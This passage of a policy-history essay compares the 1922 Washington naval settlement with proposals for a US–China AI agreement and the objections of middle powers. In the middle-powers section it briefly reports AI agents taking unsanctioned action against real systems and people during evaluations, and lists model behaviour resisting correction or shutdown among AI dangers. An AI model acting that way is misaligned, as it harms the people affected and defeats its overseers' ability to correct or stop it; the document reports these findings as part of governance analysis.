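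The argument took up most of January. Balfour had realised that the statement covered every British island in the Pacific, so on the 10th he proposed limiting the freeze to the area between the equator and 30 degrees north and between 110 and 180 degrees east. This area included the Bonins and Amami-Oshima but not New Guinea or the Aleutian Islands off Alaska. Kato advised Tokyo to agree, saying he saw "nothing to do but accept". Japan had accepted the 10:6 ratio on condition that it got the freeze, he argued, so if the freeze fell through, the ratio would in theory lapse too and leave Japan in a very weak position. The Japanese government at first called the proposal unfair, but by 21 January it was willing to freeze the Bonins and Amami-Oshima, as long as the agreement made clear that they were part of Japan proper.

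Then Hughes asked for more. On 23 January he said that the freeze must also cover Okinawa, since it was closer to the Philippines than Amami-Oshima was and the Senate would want to know why Japan could fortify it. Tokyo gave way on Okinawa and on the Kurile Islands in the north, but asked for the Aleutians in return, and on 30 January Hughes agreed. The final article divided up the Pacific like this:

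| Power | Covered by the freeze | Still free to fortify |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Philippines, Guam, Aleutians and other Pacific islands | Hawaii; islands close to the mainland United States, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone |
| British Empire | Hong Kong and Pacific islands east of 110° E | Singapore; Australia and its territories; New Zealand; islands close to Canada |
| Japan | Kuriles, Bonins, Amami-Oshima, the Ryukyus including Okinawa, Formosa, Pescadores | The main home islands |

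In the places the agreement covered, the three powers could not build new bases or fortifications, enlarge repair yards or strengthen coastal defences, though they could replace worn-out guns. Balfour had insisted that Singapore be exempt, and it lay just west of the British line.

How much the United States gave up is debatable. Before the conference, Senators Henry Cabot Lodge and Oscar Underwood had told their fellow delegate Elihu Root that Congress would never pay for the bases the navy wanted. In the 1936 discussion that Pell recorded, General Stanley Embick said that the army considered the Philippines indefensible, and Admiral William Standley pointed out that the United States had held the islands for 38 years without fortifying them. On this view, Hughes gave up bases that the United States was never going to build.

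But Congress could have changed its mind, and the treaty protected Japan against that until the end of 1936. The official who reviewed the minutes in 1936 concluded that the United States had agreed to the freeze "largely by way of concession to Japan". The diplomat Norman Davis said at the same meeting that the United States had surrendered its superiority in the Pacific for a pledge of political stability. The United States gave up little that Japan did not value more, and Thomas Buckley, another contributor to Goldstein and Maurer, sees the whole conference as a series of such exchanges. Japan does well on the authorship test here because it asked for and got an article that Hughes had not planned, although Hughes and Balfour did much to decide which islands it covered.

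### What the codebreakers told Hughes

Throughout the conference, Hughes received translations of Japanese diplomatic messages without Kato's knowledge. They came from the "Black Chamber", a codebreaking office in New York that had broken the Japanese diplomatic ciphers. The State and War Departments jointly funded it, and Herbert Yardley, a former code clerk, ran it. According to a short U.S. Army history of the episode, nearly 5,000 messages were deciphered or translated, and knowing Japan's lowest acceptable ratio put the Americans in a powerful position.

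The most useful message was one from Tokyo that the office intercepted on 28 November. It told the delegates to avoid any clash with Britain or the United States and ranked four outcomes, which Markle sets out:

1. A ratio of 10:7.
2. A ratio of 10:6.5.
3. A ratio of 10:6, with *Mutsu* replacing the older *Settsu* and an agreement to reduce or freeze Pacific defences.
4. Hughes's original 10:6, which the delegates should avoid if possible.

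Japan got the third. Hughes knew from the message that he did not need to offer 10:6.5. The extra half point would have given Japan about 26,250 tons, which is a twentieth of the American limit and somewhat less than one *Mutsu*. The NSA's history *The Black Chamber* (2021) says that the decrypts helped the negotiators bring Japan to its minimum position. The NSA historian Nedved (2023), in *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley*, agrees that they showed Japan would settle for less than its delegates were asking.

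The translations may have made less difference than this suggests. Hughes had announced 10:6 on the first day and never moved from it, so he would probably have held firm for some time without any secret information. Ambassador Warren also told him on 23 November, after ordinary conversations in Tokyo, that he had no reason to make great concessions to Kato. The translations reached Hughes between a day and two weeks late, and the NSA describes their importance as "mixed". Markle concludes that they mostly confirmed a plan Hughes already had.

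The telegrams could also mislead. Markle infers from them that the demand for 10:7 came from the delegates in Washington rather than from Tokyo, and suggests that Hughes drew the same conclusion. But Asada's research shows that the ratio was an old doctrine of the Japanese navy, and Kato told Hughes on 2 December that experts had worked it out in Tokyo some time before. Diplomatic telegrams were a poor guide to what the navy believed, and could show at most that the cabinet would not let the conference fail for the sake of 70 per cent.

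The ranking also shows that Hughes did not take everything he could have. Tokyo had asked its delegates to avoid the fourth outcome but had not forbidden it. If Hughes had read the message by mid-December, he knew he might get 10:6 without giving Japan either *Mutsu* or the freeze, yet he gave it both. He may have considered them minor concessions, or he may have wanted a Japanese government that could defend the treaty at home. In either case, he treated Japan as more than a state to be pressured into signing.

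### Who could end the treaty

Article XXIII kept the Five-Power Treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. Any signatory could end it for all five on that date by giving notice two years earlier, as Japan did in 1934. Without such notice, the treaty would continue until two years after a signatory gave notice. All five had to meet within a year of any notice.

All five signatories had the same right to give notice to terminate the treaty. Under Article XXI, any of them could also call a conference if it thought changed circumstances affected its security, and under Article XXII, any of them at war could suspend most of its obligations. Because all five held these rights equally, the rights do not settle the dependence test.

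The case for a core of three is strong on grounds of dependence, since the other four powers would have had great difficulty writing a new treaty without Japan. If Japan had continued building its sixteen new capital ships, the United States would have had a strong reason to keep building too, and Britain would then have had to build as well to keep its equality. The arrangement Hughes suggested on 1 December fits this view, since it would have released Japan from the entire naval agreement if the Americans fortified Guam.

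Britain and the United States could not easily go ahead without Japan, so they lacked the go-it-alone power that Gruber describes. But this did not give Japan a strong bargaining position, because it had even more to fear from failure than they did, and any threat to let the talks fail was also a threat to Japan. On 1 December Kato warned Tokyo that failure would lead to a naval race, which would leave Japan with less than the 60 per cent it was refusing.

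### Where the two readings disagree

People in Japan argued over whether their country was a full party to the settlement before historians did. The New Zealand Herald's *European Navies* (1921) reported that one Tokyo newspaper thought the small ratio pointed to an American plan to threaten and overpower Japan. Another, the *Yorozu Choho*, called naval limitation part of an old scheme for "Anglo-Saxon domination". But in March 1922 Kato, back in Tokyo, told the cabinet that everyone had shown a spirit of concession and self-sacrifice. He also called the American proposal the most statesmanlike coup any nation had ever made, the Wanganui Chronicle's *Japan and the World* (1922) reported.

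Nobody disputes the terms, or that Hughes was reading Japanese telegrams. The two readings differ over how much each fact matters. If the ratio was the main part of the settlement, the important fact is that it never moved, and *Mutsu* and the freeze were lesser concessions to Japan. If the settlement was a package, the freeze matters as much as the ratio, because it made the larger American fleet less dangerous to Japan.

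Kato Kanji was sure that Britain and the United States worked together against Japan, but Kato Tomosaburo denied it. The record of the meetings partly supports both views. In mid-December Balfour and Hughes bargained hard against each other, but in January they pressed Japan together over the islands.

The other open question is whether Japan would have refused Hughes's original terms. If it would have, its signature depended on keeping *Mutsu* and getting the freeze, and it belongs in the core. The telegram of 28 November suggests that Japan might have signed anyway, but Hughes never made it choose between his original terms and no treaty.

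## The case for a US–China agreement on AI that others join later

Some writers on AI want the United States and China to form a two-power core, as Britain and the United States arguably did in 1922. Their aims differ widely. One draft treaty would stop anyone from building more capable AI, possibly for decades, while the most modest proposals would only have the two governments keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists.

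Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison made an early version of the case in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They wrote that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most advanced models. They argued that this gave the two governments a brief chance to agree on guidelines before countries built AI into their security systems.

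They wanted President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping to begin by talking privately. Each would explain how he saw the risks, what his country was doing about the worst of them, and how it kept its companies from exporting them. A joint group of scientists would then advise the two leaders. Formal negotiations would come later, "initially among countries with advanced AI programs", and would aim for an international framework and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

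Kissinger and Allison's plan is a weak form of two-power core. The two leaders would exchange views first, but a wider group would write the rules, so the plan only partly meets the timing test. Kissinger and Allison also rejected a pause in AI development and a global authority over it. In their view, no great power had ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. They drew hope from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union found that they both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

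The leaders have since had that conversation. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI. In 2023 Kissinger and Allison described Chinese companies as building proprietary equivalents of ChatGPT. *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), a ChinaFile exchange among China specialists, describes those companies as making up for weaker chips by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two governments could restrict a model kept on a company's servers, but not recall one that people have already downloaded.

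The American company Anthropic caused another change in April 2026, when it announced Mythos, a model it considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly. One of the ChinaFile contributors writes that members of the Trump administration, which had opposed restrictions on AI companies, then began to say that some regulation might be prudent.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

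Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, make the most detailed proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. They want to stop progress towards it until researchers know how to make it safe.

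The draft would cap the arithmetic operations used to train a new AI model at 10²⁴. Some existing models exceed this limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴. A developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Anyone could do smaller runs freely, and people could keep using existing models.

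To enforce these limits, members would have to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and open it to monitoring. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters' estimates of training times explain why they chose such a small number:

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
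| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours |

With 16 hidden chips, a cheat would need two years to reach the forbidden level. With 1,000 it would need less than two weeks.

But as methods improve, the number of operations developers need to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. After two and a half years at that rate, one chip could do what takes 16 chips today, and inspectors could never find every chip. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into better AI chips.

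Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty of 1922 as a precedent because it set limits below what navies already had, so states had to scrap ships, and because each signatory provided an inventory of its fleet. They do not cite it as a precedent for two powers leading the rest.

#### A council of two

An Executive Council would run the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. It would adopt the budget, approve surprise inspections, amend the treaty and oversee a technical body that tracks chips. Its decisions would need consensus, so each country would have a veto. The drafters argue for starting with only two members because no AI agreement could work without both countries and because a small council can change the rules quickly.

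The council could ignore amendments suggested by other members and put its own into effect without those members' consent. American and Chinese inspectors would decide whether a company in France or India could train a medium-sized model. The junior members would have little formal power beyond an invitation to a review conference every three years, whereas even France and Italy had the same right as Britain to end the 1922 treaty.

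The council could grow, but the draft contains no procedure for choosing new members. The drafters expect it might admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development, and they leave the rest to negotiation. Both founders would have to agree to any change in the council's structure. Each new member would also gain a veto, which would make the council slower than the drafters want. In the meantime, the council could invite selected countries to its debates without a vote.

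#### Joining and refusing

The drafters sketch one possible route to the agreement, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets.
2. They set up secure communication channels, tell each other about their most important AI systems every year and give notice of large training runs. Other countries start to disclose information in the same format.
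3. They lead negotiations on the limits and test ways of checking compliance on each other.
4. The full agreement takes effect, with as many countries as possible.

Two further stages cover the research needed for safe superintelligence and, eventually, its creation.

Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once they understand the danger. Joining could also bring small side payments. Members could share AI resources, so a country would not need to pay for its own programme, and only the council's members would fund the regular budget.

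The penalties for staying out are much larger. Members would by default refuse to sell outside countries AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need permission to sell those countries other advanced chips. Sanctions and visa bans could follow. If there were credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, any member could, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members would have promised in advance not to retaliate. The council would review such an attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

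A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After that it would face the same threat of force as any other outsider.

The drafters call access to chips a positive incentive to join. But most countries can already buy AI chips without signing anything. The agreement would end that access and restore it only to countries that sign, so it would rely mainly on what Gruber calls go-it-alone power.

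Yet the United States and China, unlike the leading states in Gruber's argument, would gain from going ahead alone only for a while. The drafters estimate that a US–China halt without global enforcement would fail "likely in a couple of years", when the next country caught up and put them both in danger again. That is why the draft allows force against countries that never signed it.

### Ferguson's case for détente

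The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, wants a détente, a deliberate easing of tension, based on AI arms control. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union did not feel ready to discuss limits until its strategic forces had caught up with America's, but Ferguson thinks China needs to talk now because it is behind. The AI model Mythos could find flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for decades, and he expected the United States to have such a model at least six months before China.

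Xi might reasonably fear an American cyberattack during that time. Ferguson worries that Xi would act first by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. An arms control agreement would give China a safer way to protect itself.

Ferguson's case for American restraint is partly about money, as Britain's was in 1921. The United States has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, and its war with Iran showed that it could destroy thousands of targets but could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz at an acceptable cost. He concludes that the United States cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race with anyone.

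China's reason for wanting an agreement is also a reason for the United States to refuse one. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using computer chips to enforce treaties, finds that even a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning the AI race might sign, depending on how much it values victory and how likely it thinks catastrophe is.

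In a simplified example with invented numbers, an agreement is worth 1 to the leading country, winning the race safely is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth nothing. The leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5, or 0.96, and the leader should sign. If it is only 10 per cent, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.08, and the leader should refuse. The other country could then offer concessions worth at least 0.08, a side payment within the pair.

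Ferguson wants the United States and China to use their "duopoly on advanced AI" to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb from the late 1960s. He does not explain what other countries would have to sign or why they would agree to it. He reports Anthropic's estimate that open-source models, foreign programmes and others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. Six months from April 2026 was October, so such a regime might have to deal from the start with models that neither government controls.

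### Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much narrower aim around the time of the May summit. In remarks that ChinaFile quotes, he said the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. One contributor suggests starting with biological weapons. The two governments might agree that companies selling synthetic DNA should screen it, or that AI companies should build in safeguards against helping people make such weapons.

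An understanding like this is easier to reach because neither government would give up anything it wants. There is no ratio to negotiate, and each has its own reasons to comply. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons worked this way, with neither country's decision to keep humans in control depending on the other's.

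The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, would settle for even less. In July it wrote that agreeing on the same safety measures mattered far less than both countries getting better at safety (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In May it had also warned both sides against sharing too much, such as how they try to get models to disclose sensitive data (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Some AI dangers involve only the US and Chinese governments. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to the American and Chinese experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Terrorism can involve other countries, because a terrorist could order DNA from a third-country company that does not screen orders. A narrow US–China understanding would therefore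 still need other countries' help, though it would offer them no treaty to join.

Greminger (2026) argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get the two rivals to negotiate. He also supports a global compact proposed by the Strategic Foresight Group. The compact would avoid heavy regulation, and states would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum safeguards and on how to respond together.

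The Center for American Progress (2026), another American think tank, went further than this but not as far as the draft treaty. It wanted the two governments to discuss the danger of losing control of AI and to begin talking about how to moderate the speed of its development.

### What the argument needs

The case for starting with two countries usually rests on four premises, although the narrower proposals need less from each:

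1. The United States and China have most of the capability to build dangerous AI.
2. Two governments can agree faster than many.
3. Other countries will follow.
4. The pair can enforce the terms.

The US and China need a long enough lead in AI that nobody else could build a sufficiently dangerous model before joining the agreement. Having most of the capability is not enough, because a single such model could harm everyone. In 1922, by contrast, a country with a small fleet was not much of a threat to one with a large fleet. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) starts from a larger group, all the NATO countries and China, and still assumes that some states outside it would have "much less but non-negligible capability". *The Closing Window* (2026) says a US–China agreement could work if each country brought in its allies, but warns that this would become harder if AI development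 spread to more places.

Speed matters because AI changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recommends starting with domestic rules, then adding bilateral enforcement and finally a multilateral treaty, because waiting for an ideal treaty would leave a dangerous gap. It says that nuclear governance developed in this order, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, four years before the first US–Soviet limits on missiles. Its bilateral stage also relies heavily on export controls, which the United States has imposed on China without its agreement.

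Two governments will agree faster than many only if each can decide its own position. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither has a single body with clear authority to evaluate advanced models. Speed also depends on the subject of the talks. At Washington, three governments settled the naval ratio in less than five weeks, then spent most of January arguing over a few islands. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would instead begin with America's allies, which already cooperate on testing AI. In his plan for a joint American and allied AI project, agreements with adversaries come last.

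Whether others will follow depends on what they would gain or lose by doing so, and the proposals differ greatly on this:

| Proposal | Why other countries would join | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison | Every country wants the benefits of AI without the dangers | Shared benefit |
| Scher and colleagues | Lower risk of extinction, some shared resources, and the loss of chips if they refuse | Mostly pressure |
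| Ferguson | Not explained | None stated |
| Greminger | Protection from extreme risks | Shared benefit |
| Belfield (allies first) | Only countries with approved AI rules could import advanced chips | Mostly pressure |

Shared benefit can persuade other governments to join only if they believe in the danger and trust the two powers to deal with it fairly. A government that thinks superintelligence is far away would see only the burdens of the draft treaty. Even one that fears superintelligence might prefer to leave those burdens to others. Pressure can work on governments that don't share the two powers' fears, but only if the two powers control something those governments cannot do without.

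For AI, the input to restrict would be chips, and the United States and China do not control them alone. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential for producing them. This concentration makes chips easier to track, but the two powers would need help from Taiwan and the Netherlands to deny chips to anyone else. Ferguson doubts that the United States can count on a Dutch company to enforce its sanctions while relations with Europe are so poor.

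*The Closing Window* argues that leaders who were worried enough to restrain their own AI programmes would probably be worried enough to punish violators. But limiting one's own companies is very different from bombing another country's data centre, especially if that country is the other power's partner. The United States and China would each have to tolerate the other attacking one of their partners.

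The two would also have to restrain each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this problem for deals such as Plan A, a five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It concludes that a pause between two rivals lasts only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and that this time runs out sooner when the two are more alike. Parity made the naval treaty acceptable to Britain and the United States, but battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, whereas two equal powers in AI might have very little warning. And if the United States or China withdrew from the draft treaty, no one could easily make that country surrender its chips.

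## Middle powers' objections to a US–China settlement, and their means of resisting it

Even if the United States and China agreed on limits for AI and trusted each other to keep them, they would still need help from governments that had no part in writing the terms. Some of these governments resent the prospect of two powers deciding the matter, and a few could obstruct a settlement.

Middle powers have three complaints: they have no say in the rules, they can lose access to the technology, and they are exposed to risks that others create. A single agreement could ease one complaint and worsen another. For example, a halt to more capable models would make everyone safer if it worked, but countries without such models would lose the chance to get them.

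### No say in the rules

Xi's September visit to Washington produced an emergency line for AI incidents but no agreement to slow development. That week, the economist García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, put Europe "firmly in the N-2 group", meaning every country except the United States and China. She placed it there because, despite its large economy, it is far behind both countries in compute and frontier models.

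Europe had tried to take part. On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed slowing the pace of frontier AI, and eight EU states backed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. The EU's AI Act already provides for model evaluations, incident reports and capability thresholds, but García Herrero thinks neither Washington nor Beijing wants to use it. She expects the two to manage incidents between themselves, with the US leading a club of allies and China one of developing countries. The EU, she argues, would lack leverage and be left to regulate products it does not make.

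She objects partly because the two presidents agreed on too little. In 1921 France wanted more battleships than the larger naval powers would allow it, whereas these European leaders want tighter limits on AI than either president has accepted. They might welcome a US–China agreement to slow down, even while resenting being excluded from the talks.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants middle powers to respond together. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, he argued that countries left out of negotiations lose out to those taking part, and that a country negotiating alone with a much stronger one bargains from weakness. In *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, McElroy (2026) argues that middle powers must find a workaround, and thinks this idea guided Carney's visit to Europe in September.

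The Indian politician Manish Tewari (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Middle Powers In The Fourth Industrial Era* that middle powers depend on a great-power order that they "critique but cannot mould". In his account, the older liberal order gave them some attention, places in coalitions and a part in setting norms in return for military and diplomatic support. If the two AI powers no longer need that support, they have less reason to offer these side payments.

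Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, asked for a share of the AI industry as well as a voice. "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence," he told a conference in Shanghai in July, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the same conference that "a handful of countries" could not govern AI. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) lists the building and testing of AI among the things over which the rest of the world has little say. A seat at a US–China negotiation would not fully resolve that complaint, because companies build the models and do much of the testing.

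Middle powers can leave others out too. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026), five were Latin American, the other six were high-income OECD members, and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the drafting committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

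### Losing access to the technology

In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, including some of America's closest partners. The administration also appeared to press OpenAI into limiting its newest model, GPT-5.6. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), concludes that many countries' access to frontier AI is subject to "the whims of the U.S. government".

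*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) dates the order to Anthropic to 12 June and the return of its models to 1 July. The interruption was short, but being an ally did not protect a country from it. A country that loses access to Mythos may also find vulnerabilities in its own software later than an attacker does.

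Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes a slower form of dependence in Latin America. A country might run its power grid, ports or soy exports on AI platforms from foreign cloud companies. The systems could save money and energy, but in a diplomatic or corporate dispute the supplier could withhold updates or services, and food exports might suffer. The government would also hesitate to challenge the supplier on other matters.

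Countries could try to avoid such trouble by aligning with one AI superpower. Chatham House, a British think tank, finds that this offers stability, speed and advanced technology without the full cost of developing it. In exchange, the junior partner may have to accept the superpower's standards, and it has few options if the superpower's priorities change, as they did with the June order.

A US–China settlement could make the problem worse. A government that loses access to American models can now turn to Chinese ones, but if the two powers agreed to stop their strongest models from spreading, as Ferguson proposes, both might cut off access at the same time. Outsiders cannot count on open access if the talks fail, either, because continued rivalry can also lead to restrictions. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, a great power that expects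 AI to give it a decisive military advantage is likely to guard its systems from third parties as well as from its rival.

### Risks that others create

A few companies decide how the most capable models behave, but the models can do harm anywhere. Schwab and colleagues write that each middle power must govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". They define middle powers as places that host no frontier developer but still have influence as markets or regional rule-makers, which includes Kenya and Nigeria as well as richer countries.

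The dangers Schwab and colleagues list include help with biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during ten evaluation runs. Britain had no frontier developer of its own by Schwab and colleagues' definition, yet it had to deal with the behaviour of frontier models.

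The complaint also has an economic version. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that countries without a frontier developer bear AI's disruptive effects but receive few of its gains. A safety agreement between the United States and China would not change that, and might make it permanent by fixing who is allowed to develop what.

Governments can worry about both risk and access. They may want stricter limits on others' use of powerful models and a guarantee that their own hospitals and companies can use them. This is reasonable, but it makes the middle powers hard to satisfy with any one set of terms.

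### Two rival coalitions

So far the United States and China have each been gathering their own coalition, and have not presented other countries with a joint settlement to accept or refuse.

| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading power | United States | China |
| Start | 2025 | Founding agreement of 16 July 2026 |
| Membership | 25 signatories, as of October 2026 | 38 founding members, as of November 2026 |
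| Form | Non-binding declaration | Intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai |
| Main purpose | Secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals | Cooperation on AI development and governance, especially with developing countries |

Twenty-nine countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed the WAICO agreement in July (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The next day, Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). On 9 November, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman gave the figure of 38 and announced that China had become the first member to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026, in Chinese). The organisation was still being set up, so its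 membership is better evidence of interest in China's offer than of influence over AI rules.

In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter that would bar countries from belonging to both coalitions. The letter was addressed to the 35 countries that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June, according to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some had joined Pax Silica, and others had only said they wanted to work with Washington on AI. TechCentral noted that South Africa was not among the 35.

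The department's officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." They ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", without naming China. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the inducement as access to shared AI investment opportunities and the penalty as exclusion. The draft had no date. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that Reuters could not establish when the department would send the draft or whether officials might still change it. The article also quotes a Chinese trade expert who accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" across the world market.

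Kazakhstan belongs to both coalitions. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington about three weeks before the country signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. RUSI, a British defence think tank, found in October that no other Pax Silica signatory had also signed the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan has critical minerals that the United States wants, but it needs American chips. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia processors, and the first arrived late because the country had to wait for an American export licence.

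On 9 November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described Kazakhstan as having two AI partnerships. American officials had not given up on WAICO's members either. The US State Department's grant notice, *NOFO FY26 Pax Silica AI Assistance Project*, lists 21 priority economies, including Kazakhstan and Indonesia.

Countries courted by both China and the United States can play one against the other. China promises developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and the United States offers investment and chips. An AI settlement between the two might reduce this competition for partners. A country such as Kazakhstan could then lose some of its bargaining power, even if it kept any benefits it already had.

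### What outsiders can withhold or offer

A few middle powers are home to suppliers that AI developers cannot easily replace, above all ASML and TSMC. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* considers how a coalition of such countries could use this leverage to protect its own AI project. The United States might try to stop the project by imposing tariffs, sharing less intelligence, blocking access to Nvidia chips or restricting American AI coding tools. To counter this, the coalition would have to threaten to slow or divert its supplies of chipmaking inputs, including ASML's machines.

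Carrying out that threat would reduce the suppliers' sales, and a shortage of chips would hurt their own AI plans as well as America's. A threat to refuse a new request would be more believable. If Washington and Beijing asked the Netherlands to stop sales to a third country, the Dutch government could say no without starting a confrontation over existing trade. The two powers would then have to punish it or find another way to enforce their agreement.

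Countries with land, electricity and money have less direct influence. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* recommends that they host secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access, buy shares in those companies, and use enough frontier AI to make cutting them off costly. Kazakhstan is trying part of this by building a site at Ekibastuz with an American developer. Its AI minister plans 100,000 processors and $10 billion of investment there.

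A guarantee of access is hard to enforce against the government that controls the chips and models. In June Anthropic cut off foreign customers who strongly wanted to keep using Mythos, because the US government told it to. A data centre full of American processors would give the host country some bargaining power, but the host would still need replacement chips and software updates. The host could also seize the site, but foreign companies would then probably stop building data centres there.

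*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* bases its whole strategy on the premise that the United States needs middle powers' help to beat China. A US–China settlement would weaken that premise, because the United States would have less reason to reward its partners for taking its side in a race it had agreed to slow or stop. But suppliers of chips and machines would keep more of their influence, because the two powers would need them to enforce the settlement.

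### Open-weight models

A country that downloads an open-weight model can adapt it without asking anyone and keep using it after a quarrel with the country where it was made. Kazakhstan's two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, were both adapted from weights published by the American company Meta.

Open-weight models are now close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, found a larger gap in cybersecurity, where governments may most want the best model. Raschka compared only publicly available models, so his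 figures understate how far open-weight models are behind those that leading companies have built but not released.

Price is a further attraction. In September, DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) for its V4 Flash model, while OpenAI charged $5 for GPT-5.5. García Herrero, who gives these prices, also reports that American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, had fallen from around 70 per cent to about 30 per cent in a year. She adds that American companies still dominated the expensive end of the market.

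For most uses, then, losing access to American models would set a country back by only a few months. But the gap stays this small only if Chinese companies keep publishing their best work. If a settlement stopped them, outsiders would have to fall back on American open-weight models, which are further behind. If American companies stopped publishing as well, outsiders could keep the models they had downloaded but would fall further behind each time the closed models improved. They could also go on training their own, as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere already do, although Schwab and colleagues count neither as a frontier developer.

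The same downloads are a problem for the two powers, because a government that wanted to keep adapting them could decline to look for them. This would do little damage to a ban on very large training runs, which need too much equipment to hide easily, but much more to an agreement meant to keep existing dangerous abilities away from criminals and terrorists.

### Pooling resources

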